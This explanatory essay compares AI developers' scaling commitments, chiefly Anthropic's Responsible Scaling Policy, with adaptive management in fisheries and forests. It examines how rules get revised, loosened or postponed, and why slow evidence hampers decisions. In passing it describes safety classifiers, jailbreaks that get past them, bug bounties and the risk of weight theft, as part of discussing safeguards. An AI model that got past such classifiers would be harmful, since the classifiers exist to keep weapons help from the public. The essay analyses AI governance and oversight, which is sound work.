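# Revising AI scaling commitments without eroding them: lessons from adaptive management

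## What adaptive management and AI scaling commitments are

Adaptive management is a method for managing a fishery, forest or river when nobody is certain how it will respond. The agency in charge writes down what it expects a decision to do, makes the decision, measures the result, and uses any difference from what it expected to improve the next decision. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s. Agencies have since included it in many plans but carried it out much less often.

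A scaling commitment is an AI developer's published promise to apply specified safeguards, or to hold back, when its models reach specified capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, calling it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Eleven other developers had published similar commitments by the end of 2025.

Adaptive management and AI scaling commitments both involve writing rules before the relevant facts are known, with the intention of correcting them later. Anyone allowed to correct a rule can also weaken it, and natural resource agencies have dealt with that problem for decades longer than AI companies have.

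### The adaptive management cycle

*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) gave the method much of its framework. C. S. Holling was an ecologist whose group worked partly at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. The group objected to plans that settle everything at the start. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of the book for officials, gives the example of the spruce budworm, an insect that eats Canadian forests. Spraying suppressed the budworm and saved jobs, but years of it left the forest more vulnerable to outbreaks. By then, few options remained, and those were costly. Large investments in a programme tend to lead to this result because the people who made them become committed to continuing.

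Holling's colleague Carl Walters turned the idea into a theory of decisions. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), he argued that managers learn how much harvest a population can bear mainly by harvesting it, because laboratory work and small field studies miss effects that appear only at full scale.

*Adaptive management of natural resources* (Williams, 2011) describes a version of the cycle with a set-up phase and a loop. During set-up, the agency and its stakeholders agree on a measurable objective and list the possible actions. They also write down competing models of how the system works, each precise enough to yield a prediction, and design monitoring that can distinguish between them. In the loop, the agency acts, monitors the result, compares it with each model's prediction, puts more confidence in the model that predicted better, and acts again. From time to time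 it also revisits the set-up, including the objectives. Williams cautions that learning becomes difficult if an agency revises the set-up about as often as it revises its actions.

Written predictions distinguish adaptive management from trial and error. A manager who tries something, dislikes the result and tries something else cannot tell which belief was wrong. In *Adaptive Management*, the US Interior Department's guide, Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009) complain that many managers think they are practising the method when they only monitor and occasionally change course.

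Walters's main example was the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Managers there decide how many adult fish to leave uncaught so they can spawn, and the offspring return four years later. In records from 1939 to 1973, returns rose roughly in step with spawners, which suggested that the fishery had been taking too many fish. Nobody could tell from the records where the rise would stop. Walters drew two curves that fit the data. With $S$ for spawners and $R$ for returning fish, both in millions, the first is $R = S e^{1.96 - 0.44S}$, which falls when there are too many spawners. The second is $R = S/(0.1237 + 0.1025S)$, which keeps rising towards a maximum. The curves predict similar returns at 1.5 million spawners, 5.5 and 5.4 million, but at 3 million spawners they predict 5.7 and 7.0 million.

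How long it takes to find out which curve is right depends on the number of spawners. Suppose a manager starts at even odds between the two curves. After each return, the manager applies Bayes's rule, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two curves assigned to the number of fish that came back. Walters gave the random variation in returns a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 30 percent. On average, each return then adds $d^2/2\sigma^2$ to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the correct curve, where $d$ is the gap between the logarithms of the two predictions. The manager can expect to reach odds of twenty to one after about thirteen years at 3 million spawners, but it would take more than a thousand years at 1.5 million.

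So a manager can monitor diligently for a whole career and learn nothing, which is why adaptive management is divided into passive and active forms. A passive manager takes the best available model, acts as though it were true, and changes course when the evidence contradicts it. That works when ordinary decisions are informative. On the Fraser they were not, and a passive manager could have stayed indefinitely at a poor harvest level where both curves make the same prediction. An active manager chooses some actions partly to learn from them, which here meant letting many more fish spawn and giving up catch in the meantime. Walters found that small adjustments are a bad compromise because they annoy the industry and their effects are lost in the noise, so long-run harvests are best with either no deliberate changes or large ones.

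When Walters and a colleague proposed the salmon experiment in 1976, some biologists objected that fishermen would lose catch and, with it, confidence in the managers, and that further research might settle the matter without disturbing anyone. Walters replied to the second objection that disease and crowding on the spawning grounds appear only when many fish are there. He accepted that some disturbances are too risky to justify, however much they would teach. AI developers reach that limit early, because they cannot release a dangerous model without safeguards to see whether someone builds a weapon with it. Most of their learning therefore has to come from tests and near misses.

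### The if-then commitment

Biological weapons are the standard example of how a scaling commitment works. The research group METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous pathogen today. A language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work would make that expertise widely available.

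*If* a model can do this, *then* its developer has to ensure that users cannot get that help from it and that nobody can steal its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A thief could run the model without any restrictions. If the developer cannot keep users from getting that help, it keeps the model out of use, even inside the company. A developer that cannot prevent theft secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. The "if" is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the commitment calls for stronger safeguards.

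Anthropic (2023) had adopted a policy of this kind a week earlier, with advice from the same group. The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which could produce some weapons-related information, but not reliably enough to be useful. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

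Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It designed the tests to trigger somewhat below the level of real concern. If one triggered before the next level's security was ready, the company would pause training. In 2026, Anthropic made that promise dependent on its competitors' conduct.

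Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Under the rules then in force, Anthropic had reason enough to apply them if it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. The main change for users was a set of classifiers, smaller programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. It protected the model's weights with more than a hundred security controls. These included requiring two people to authorise access and limiting outgoing traffic, which made it harder to copy such a large file without anyone noticing.

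The threshold has stayed much the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines it as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine have capability thresholds, eight state conditions under which the developer would halt development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. California's Senate Bill 53 borrows from these policies by requiring large developers to publish a similar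 framework and comply with it.

### Rules that come before the facts

Every developer reserved the right to revise its commitments, which is not suspicious in itself. Biosafety levels refer to pathogens that people have studied, whereas the higher ASLs refer to systems nobody has built. In 2023 Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". Its solution, which it called iterative commitments, was to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on.

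Anthropic later judged that some of the early guesses were wrong. Its 2023 policy treated early signs of self-replication as grounds for ASL-3 safeguards. A year later, the company concluded that self-replication at the level it had first chosen did not call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. Like the foresters who kept spraying, a developer unable to make such changes would spend its effort guarding against the wrong things.

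But revisions differ in kind, and the differences are easy to miss from the text of a policy alone.

*Learning* is a change to a rule that follows from evidence and serves the rule's original aim better. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. If the aim is to notice a dangerous ability in time, fewer and better tests may well serve it, even though the change looks like a loosening. The reason for the change also came from experience with the rule, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because the changelog entry includes no supporting figures.

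*Drift* is the gradual loosening of a rule without evidence about risk to explain the change. A possible instance dates from May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 and, in the same month, narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that misuse of biological knowledge would more likely come through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its restrictions, than through theft, and that few employees could manage a theft anyway. This argument about how to picture the threat may be right, but Anthropic cited no new finding about insiders. One such change is too little to establish drift, though several in the same direction, each with a plausible argument and no new evidence, would be hard to describe as anything else.

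*Postponement* means leaving a hard decision to a later stage with nothing that forces anyone to make it. Anthropic originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so reaching ASL-3 would force the decision. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, saying that capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it activated ASL-3 with no public definition of ASL-4. The critical article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* treats this as a broken promise, and reports a spokesperson's answer that the 2023 text was outdated. Anthropic had not simply abandoned the work, since the March revision added some higher thresholds. But it left open the costly part, the safeguards, and in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely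 undefined".

Anthropic made all three changes under the same procedure and could describe each as a response to experience. The pace of revision doesn't make them easier to tell apart. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and two of them revised the same threshold, for AI that automates AI research. It described most of the edits in the first of those two as clarifications. Still, this is close to the situation Williams warned about, in which the framework changes as fast as the decisions made under it and nobody can tell what a given result would have meant under the old one.

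Unlike a fisheries agency, which regulates others, an AI developer sets its own threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and amends the text, all while its competitors release new models. This raises the question of whether a rule can be revised in response to evidence and still bind the developer that wrote it.

The difficulty was already present in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which set out what to do if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic was to pause training and analyse whether the model was really dangerous or the test had been too cautious. If the test was at fault, the company would write a new one, amend the policy with its board's approval, and resume training. This is sensible, because a test designed to give early warning will sometimes give false alarms. But the people judging the test would be doing so while a training run was on hold, which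 would give them a strong commercial reason to find the test too cautious.

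## How often adaptive management was carried out, and why it stalled

Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 adaptive management planning exercises he had joined over twenty years. Seven had led to fairly large experiments, only two of which he considered well designed, with adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not devise an experiment that seemed practical. Of the remaining sixteen, some had disappeared without a visible result, and in the others the planners were still refining their models.

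Ten years later, in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, Walters (2007) found much the same. He put the number of attempts at more than 100, on subjects ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that nobody ever ran a management experiment, and the few that ran one had serious trouble with monitoring.

Walters used "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so an agency that only monitored carefully and changed course when things went badly would have counted as a failure. His 25 cases were the ones he had worked on, and they included some very contested places, such as the Florida Everglades. But he also knew about attempts that came to nothing, which are seldom published.

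For *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer searched the literature in October 2011 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation. Only 61 were presented as accounts of adaptive management in practice, and those covered 54 separate projects. Half of the projects had quantitative results, and thirteen compared their results with an explicit model of how the system worked.

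Westgate and colleagues then checked those thirteen projects against six steps: agreeing goals with stakeholders, listing alternative actions, having a rigorous way to interpret the response, acting, monitoring regularly, and adjusting. They found that only four projects carried out all six: American waterfowl management, the reintroduction of a rare bird in New Zealand, the restoration of sand mines in Australia, and the monitoring of farm conservation schemes in Britain.

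Many of the 1,336 articles are theory or commentary by people who never set out to manage anything, so this result does not mean that adaptive management failed 95 percent of the time. The search also missed books and technical reports, where agencies publish much of their work, and any project whose managers experimented without calling it adaptive management. Westgate and colleagues suspected that these omissions explained why the thirteen included no fisheries, where the method began. On the other hand, the count may be too generous, because it includes the Northwest Forest Plan, which the insiders who evaluated it considered largely a failure.

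A later review, *A systematic review of adaptive wildlife management* (Richardson, Mill and colleagues, 2020), is more useful to someone designing a programme because it shows which steps people leave out. It went through 3,992 articles published up to 2017 and found 56 studies that reported using adaptive management on vertebrates. Ten had all seven elements the reviewers looked for. Nearly all the studies monitored regularly (94 percent), and most had clear objectives (90 percent). But only 44 percent forecast what would happen and estimated the forecast's uncertainty, and only 25 percent used their monitoring to improve the forecasts, so managers mostly skipped the steps that could have shown them they were wrong.

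### The Northwest Forest Plan

By the early 1990s, a dispute over old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest had reached deadlock. Conservationists wanted to protect the forest and its wildlife, including the northern spotted owl, while logging communities were losing their livelihoods. President Clinton held a conference on the dispute in Portland in 1993, and the government adopted the Northwest Forest Plan the next year. The plan covered about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. New reserves and existing parks and other protected land made up nearly 80 percent of that area.

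The reserves were the cautious part of the plan. For the long term, the government relied on adaptive management. It designated ten Adaptive Management Areas, covering about 1.5 million acres, where foresters could test other ways of reaching the plan's goals. The agencies could change both the rules and the boundaries of the reserves as they learned.

In *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan*, Stankey, Bormann and colleagues (2003) examined how adaptive management had gone under the plan after seven years. They interviewed fifty people, mostly the coordinators, scientists and managers responsible for the adaptive management areas. Several of the evaluators had helped write the original assessment or run the programme, so they had little reason to make it look worse than it was.

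Each area had a coordinator, but the coordinators received no training or support staff. Most estimated that they spent 20 to 25 percent of their time on the role, down from nearly all of it at the start. Dedicated funding began in 1994, but much of it ended in 1998 as budgets shrank and regional priorities shifted. The Forest Service's research station then stopped paying for the scientists it had assigned to the areas. One of the service's regional offices had deliberately issued no instructions, hoping that local staff would work out their own approaches. It never told them this, and they assumed that headquarters was not interested.

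People also disagreed about what they were supposed to be doing. Some saw the areas as a way to help local economies, and others saw them as experimental forests under a new name. The Congressional Research Service's *Adaptive Management for Ecosystem Restoration* (2011) quotes the plan's definition of adaptive management, "a continuing process of action-based planning, monitoring, researching, evaluating, and adjusting". That definition doesn't require a prediction or a comparison, and interviewees often cited any activity inside an area as an example of adaptive management, whatever its purpose.

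Stankey and colleagues found two real experiments. In the Blue River landscape, foresters were testing a 57,000-acre alternative to the reserve system, based on the natural pattern of disturbances such as fire. They had no control or second site. The Five Rivers project was closer to what Walters had in mind. It compared three ways of managing roads, plantations and streams, each on four randomly chosen areas of 1,300 acres.

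Elsewhere, the Endangered Species Act hindered experiments. One researcher wanted to test ways of producing old-growth conditions along streams, but fishery biologists and regulators opposed the project unless the researcher could supply sound evidence that it would not harm salmon. Stankey and colleagues called this a catch-22, since an experiment already known to be harmless has less to teach. But they thought the law was only part of the explanation. Official guidance allowed the areas to depart from the plan's standard rules under certain conditions, and Stankey and colleagues saw little sign that the agencies had tried to persuade the regulators. In *Learning to manage a complex ecosystem* (2006), Stankey, Clark and Bormann again blamed legal restrictions, a risk-averse culture, and too little training, staff and money.

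The adaptive management areas kept their official designation but gradually lost money and staff time, though no agency ever announced that it was giving up on learning. By 2003 the agencies still could not test many of the plan's underlying assumptions. The Bush administration nevertheless announced in late 2002 that it would reconsider two of the plan's main protections, one for rare species and one for streams. Critics had said that these protections did not work as intended, which is the kind of claim the areas could have tested.

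The reserves and logging restrictions stayed in force while the experiments stalled. On the Fraser River, where Walters had proposed his salmon experiment, delay let heavy fishing continue. Who benefits from delay therefore depends on what happens in the meantime. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training if its safeguards were late, so delay would have hurt the company. If a developer can keep training and releasing models while a safety question stays open, it has much less reason to answer the question.

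### How postponement happens

Most of the explanations for this record concern incentives. Johnson and Pine argue in *Governing for Learning* that the failures follow predictably from what institutions reward, rather than from ignorance or bad faith. Four of these incentives recur across the cases, and each leads people to postpone a decision without ever having to refuse to make it.

**Agencies have to pay for monitoring from the first year, but its benefits come later.** Walters noted that fish and bird populations seldom show their full response in less than a decade or two, by which time the main beneficiaries are the next generation of managers. When economists discount future benefits at 3 percent a year, a benefit twenty years away counts for only about 55 percent of its face value, and Walters found that experiments seldom looked worthwhile at that rate or higher ones. Many agencies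 also depend on annual budgets, which *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* (Huang 2011) lists among the main obstacles.

An agency can keep a study going but cut its length or the number of sites so much that the data cannot settle the question when the policy comes up for review. In California, even a legal duty did not secure adequate monitoring of marine reserves. The law called for an adaptive approach, and stakeholders took a large part in choosing the sites. But according to Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves, if any, were working.

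**Officials dislike admitting uncertainty.** Agency staff commonly told Walters that they had to sound confident to keep their credibility with politicians. Fisheries scientists routinely presented fish stock estimates as more certain than the data justified, because they expected the industry to seize on the high end of any range they gave. Williams and colleagues also report that many managers see admitting uncertainty as admitting incompetence.

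An official who claims to know the answer has no reason to run an experiment. On the Columbia River, agencies changed how they operated dams to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost power. Walters pointed out that switching the extra flow on and off in a planned sequence would have cost less and shown whether it helped the salmon. Without such a sequence, other changes in the river and the ocean would obscure any effect.

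Officials who cannot claim to know the answer can ask for more research. In seven of Walters's 25 cases, the agencies followed the planning workshops with years of data gathering and elaborate simulation. At one workshop, an agency representative called the models being used "toy models", which "real models" should eventually replace. More detailed models often could not help, because the historical data could not show which explanation was right. Lake trout in the Great Lakes, for example, collapsed when fishing and an invasion of parasitic sea lampreys increased at about the same time. Either could explain the collapse, and the two explanations call for different policies. An AI developer that responds to an ambiguous test result by ordering more tests of the same kind will look diligent, but it may be making the same mistake.

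**Experiments hurt identifiable people**, while the benefits of knowing more are spread widely. Walters estimated that an experimental cut in the release of hatchery salmon off British Columbia could cost commercial and recreational fishers between $10 million and $100 million a year. People defending wildlife can also be on opposite sides. Restoring spring floods below Libby Dam, on the Kootenai River, might save an endangered sturgeon but would probably damage a popular trout fishery. Environmental groups in Australia bitterly opposed an experiment on the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef because they wanted more of the reef closed altogether.

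Walters thought that some opponents of experiments had misjudged their own interests. Power companies on the Hudson River could have coordinated the refuelling of their nuclear plants to find out how much the plants harmed fish, for several million dollars a year. Environmental groups were demanding cooling towers that might cost $1 billion, so even a 10 percent chance of having to build them made the expected cost of resisting $100 million. Walters conceded that the companies had no objective way to estimate that chance. Some objections to experiments were sound. To learn whether fishing or the environment drove the changes in Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have had to keep allowing heavy fishing while the stock declined.

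But an opponent can succeed without a sound objection by securing a delay for further study, which officials can grant without taking a side.

**Nobody takes responsibility for the decision to change course.** Decision-makers who act get immediate complaints and may turn out to be wrong. If they wait, they can describe the delay as careful planning, and ecological problems sometimes go away by themselves. Even a short delay may be enough to leave the decision to a successor. Walters therefore considered inaction a rational choice for many officials, and doubted that better arguments would persuade them to act. In 2007 Walters cited another cause, a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of starting a complicated programme.

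Johnson and Pine describe the typical result as a programme with "data but no learning". Its managers have written down no competing hypotheses and set no rule for what will change if the results differ from expectations. Johnson and Pine recommend making someone responsible for moving scientists, stakeholders and decision-makers from analysis to action. That person would still need a decision-maker with clear authority. On the Missouri River, a formal committee brought the interested parties together, but some of those parties also worked outside the committee to restrict what the agencies could do.

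An AI company should have less trouble here, since one organisation pays for the tests, receives the results and can act on them. But it can still be tempted to wait. Anthropic put off defining its ASL-4 safeguards even though it alone controlled the timing.

It is hard to say which of these causes matters most. *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management* (Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring this, by tallying the obstacles described in 65 papers on wildlife. Of the obstacles with empirical support, 73 percent concerned how the process was run, such as vague objectives, lack of money and poor leadership. Laws and institutions accounted for 14 percent, and the ecosystem for 13 percent. The tally shows how often papers mentioned an obstacle, not how much harm it did. Still, it fits what happened in the Northwest, where the agencies had more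 freedom to experiment than they used.

### Permits now, adjustments later

Habitat conservation plans show how a regulator can agree to leave some questions about protecting a species until after a project has started. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose project would harm a protected species can get a permit by agreeing to a plan to limit and make up for the harm. Where nobody knows whether the measures will work, the plan may provide for monitoring and later adjustments, but the landowner can start building or logging as soon as they have the permit.

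The government also assures permit holders that there will be "no surprises", meaning that if something unforeseen happens, it will not require them to provide more land, water or money than they agreed to. It offers this because few landowners would accept an open-ended obligation. But the permit holder then secures the main benefit before anyone knows whether the protection is adequate. If the protection unexpectedly fails, either the government pays for more or the species suffers, and a later adjustment can protect only the habitat that is left.

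Huang warns that agencies can use poorly designed adaptive management to justify delay and avoid politically controversial limits on economic activity. She also considers the method unsuitable for irreversible decisions. A developer does something similar when it releases a model now and promises to work out stronger safeguards later, and if it has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back.

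### Whether partial adaptive management was better than none

One defence of agencies that monitored and adjusted without proper experiments is that they still did better than they would have with a fixed plan. Westgate and colleagues are sympathetic. They consider this passive form of adaptive management the right choice when more information would not improve decisions much, and they know of no clearly better alternative. They argue that ordinary trial and error can look better only because it hides the uncertainty.

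One good example is a programme in north-east Scotland to remove American mink, an invasive predator. It reviewed its monitoring data every six months and moved its traps accordingly, which made trapping more efficient. Richardson and colleagues point out that the trappers had no model of the mink population, so they learned less than they might have about how trapping affected it. On the Kootenai River, planning alone was useful. Walters and a colleague found that the timing of the sturgeon's reproductive failure ruled out the loss of nutrients or backwater habitat as its cause, so the agencies could avoid spending money on restoring either one to help the sturgeon.

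Sixteen of the studies that Richardson and colleagues examined had defined objectives and changed management in response to monitoring. Half of these met their objectives, a quarter partly met them, and 19 percent did not. That is a respectable record, but there is no comparison with similar places under fixed plans, and managers are more likely to write up a success. The Conservation Measures Partnership (2021) began its own study because many people assumed, despite little robust evidence, that adaptive management frameworks make conservation more effective.

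Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, defend even the Northwest Forest Plan, presenting it as an exception to the general lack of success on large tracts of forest. Bernard Bormann was also one of the evaluators who had been so critical in 2003. In *The evolution of adaptive management on Forest Service lands*, Bormann (2014) partly reconciled the two views, writing that the Forest Service had learned much from a "somewhat tortured application" and had used the experience to design a new approach for forests further east. That is a real benefit, but the lessons were mostly about how to run such a programme, and the plan's designers had also wanted to know whether its rules were right for the forest.

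Partial adaptive management seems to work best for decisions like where to put a mink trap, because results arrive within months and moving a trap costs little. A developer adjusting the classifiers that block dangerous requests is in a similar position. Deciding whether a capability threshold should hold up a release is more like deciding how much forest to log, because the evidence is slow to arrive and ambiguous, and a lot of money depends on the answer. This record offers little evidence that monitoring and good intentions are enough for such decisions.

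## Deciding which questions can be left to experience

A manager can often tell in advance whether a decision is more like placing a mink trap or setting a logging limit. Williams and colleagues think many disappointing programmes used adaptive management on the wrong kind of problem. Their guide for the Interior Department begins with nine yes-or-no questions, and a "no" to any of them suggests a different approach. Several are about the agency and its partners, such as whether they can state an objective and whether the law allows them to adjust.

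Adaptive management also requires a suitable problem, one in which the decision recurs, errors are reversible, the agency's actions have a measurable effect, and the results arrive before the next decision. AI scaling decisions easily meet some of these conditions but barely meet others.

### How AI decisions compare with ducks and dams

American wildlife agencies set duck-hunting rules every year, so they can use what they learn in one season to set limits for the next. A large dam is removed only once, but an agency with many dams in a watershed can apply the lessons of one removal to later ones. AI developers get plenty of repetition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

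A developer can reverse some errors but not others. If a classifier lets through too many dangerous requests, the developer can tighten it for every user at once, or withdraw the model. But it cannot recover stolen weights, because the thief keeps a working copy, and no one can undo an attack that has killed thousands of people. A single release can involve errors of both kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition of a public assessment the company issues every few months, makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company.

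Measurable effects are harder to find. Williams and colleagues warn that field monitoring seldom detects subtle differences. They also advise against adaptive management where an agency runs a small area surrounded by private land, because the neighbours' decisions may have more effect than its own. A developer can measure how often testers get past its classifiers, but not how many catastrophes the classifiers prevented, since a year without an attack looks the same whether the safeguards worked or nobody tried. An attacker whom one company turns away can also try another company's model, so the developer faces a problem similar to the agency's.

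Agencies can assess how ducks responded to one year's hunting rules before they set the next year's, whereas foresters may wait decades for a result. AI developers get results much sooner than foresters do, but their models also change much faster than forests. Williams and colleagues count such rapid change as a reason to reject adaptive management, because if a system changes faster than an agency can monitor it, the data may no longer describe the system by the time the agency has to decide.

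### Whether results arrive in time

Anthropic had this problem with biology. By early 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about viruses may still be little help to a novice at a laboratory bench. Anthropic supported a long wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work with and without a model's help. Anthropic reported that the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies end.

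Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had the same trouble and may or may not be the one Anthropic meant. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

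Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Too few people finished for the trial to show whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help.

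The models changed during the trial. Participants who could use them gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 six weeks in, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, and cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A measure from METR gives a rough idea of how much can change in that time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of $2^{t/3.6}$ over $t$ months. The table applies that rate to several intervals. One is the three-year review cycle that a 2011 bill proposed for restoring Chesapeake Bay, a project Huang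 considered a good subject for adaptive management.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| Between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| First session to publication in Hong and colleagues' trial | 7.8 | 4.5 times |
| Proposed review cycle for Chesapeake Bay | 36 | about 1,000 times |

These figures are illustrative, because skill at software may not grow at the same rate as usefulness in a laboratory. There is also a dispute about how well METR's tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found on its own research work and 41 times what Google found. The length at OpenAI also grew much more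 slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

The doubling time looks fairly solid as a description of METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. Progress may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the recent rate of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

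Even if the true doubling time were twice METR's figure, the trial would have been too slow, because its results would still have come out after a full doubling. A developer that waits for such a trial before choosing safeguards will be choosing them for a model the trial did not test.

One remedy is to get results sooner. Williams and colleagues suggest that when an outcome takes years, managers should also predict intermediate results and check those predictions as they go. Hong and colleagues similarly divided the laboratory work into 22 steps. At all but one step, a larger share of the people with models than of those without completed it, a pattern that was not visible in the final success rates. A trial designed around such steps could be shorter, although getting further through a procedure does not show that someone can make a virus.

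The other remedy is to decide later. Duck managers cannot postpone the autumn migration, but an AI developer chooses its own release dates. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Six weeks is long enough to repair and retest a classifier, but too short for a study like Hong and colleagues', whose participants needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone.

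### Learning about harm that cannot be undone

A more basic objection is that learning by doing is the wrong model for irreversible harm, and faster studies do not answer it. The method assumes that the manager will survive the mistakes and do better next time. Huang rules it out where an outcome is irreversible, and Williams and colleagues advise caution where the worst case is unacceptable, such as the extinction of a rare species. Managers can apply the lessons of a failed dam removal to the next river, but lessons from a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would come too late for the people who died.

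A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each release carries the same independent probability $p$ of catastrophe. The chance of ten releases without one is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls below 5 percent only when $p$ exceeds about 26 percent. Ten safe releases are therefore good evidence only against a very high risk. Applying even that conclusion to the next model assumes it is no more dangerous than the last ten, which is unlikely if models are becoming more capable.

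Other dangerous industries require evidence of safety earlier. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show, before it operates, that the calculated chance of core damage is below about 1 in 10,000 a year. A critic of scaling commitments could reasonably ask AI developers for something comparable. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by tracing how its parts fail and combining the probabilities. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to do the same, so AI developers would need another source of evidence.

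Where the worst case is unacceptable, Williams and colleagues suggest setting a limit that keeps the system away from it, and learning within that limit. Anthropic did this in 2023 when it designed its tests to trigger below the level of real concern. Within such a margin, a developer can learn from tests of what a model can do, from failures it provokes on purpose, and from near misses, such as an attacker who gets past one safeguard before another stops them.

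Anthropic has done this with its biological weapons classifiers. It runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that would find at least as much as all the bounty hunters together, and said it was moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing the results with those of bounties run between April and September. This is close to the adaptive management cycle, because the company stated a prediction and a way to check it, and could learn from a successful jailbreak without giving anyone a weapon.

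The margin a developer needs depends on how quickly it can respond. Suppose it tests every three months and needs another three to get stronger safeguards ready. If a model falls just short of the threshold at one test, its successors could improve for six months before those safeguards are in place. At METR's rate, their task length would grow by a factor of 3.2, so the threshold would have to be less than a third of the dangerous level. With tests every six months, the factor rises to 5.7. A biological threshold would need its own measure of ability, but a developer that tests less often or builds safeguards more slowly would still have to set it lower.

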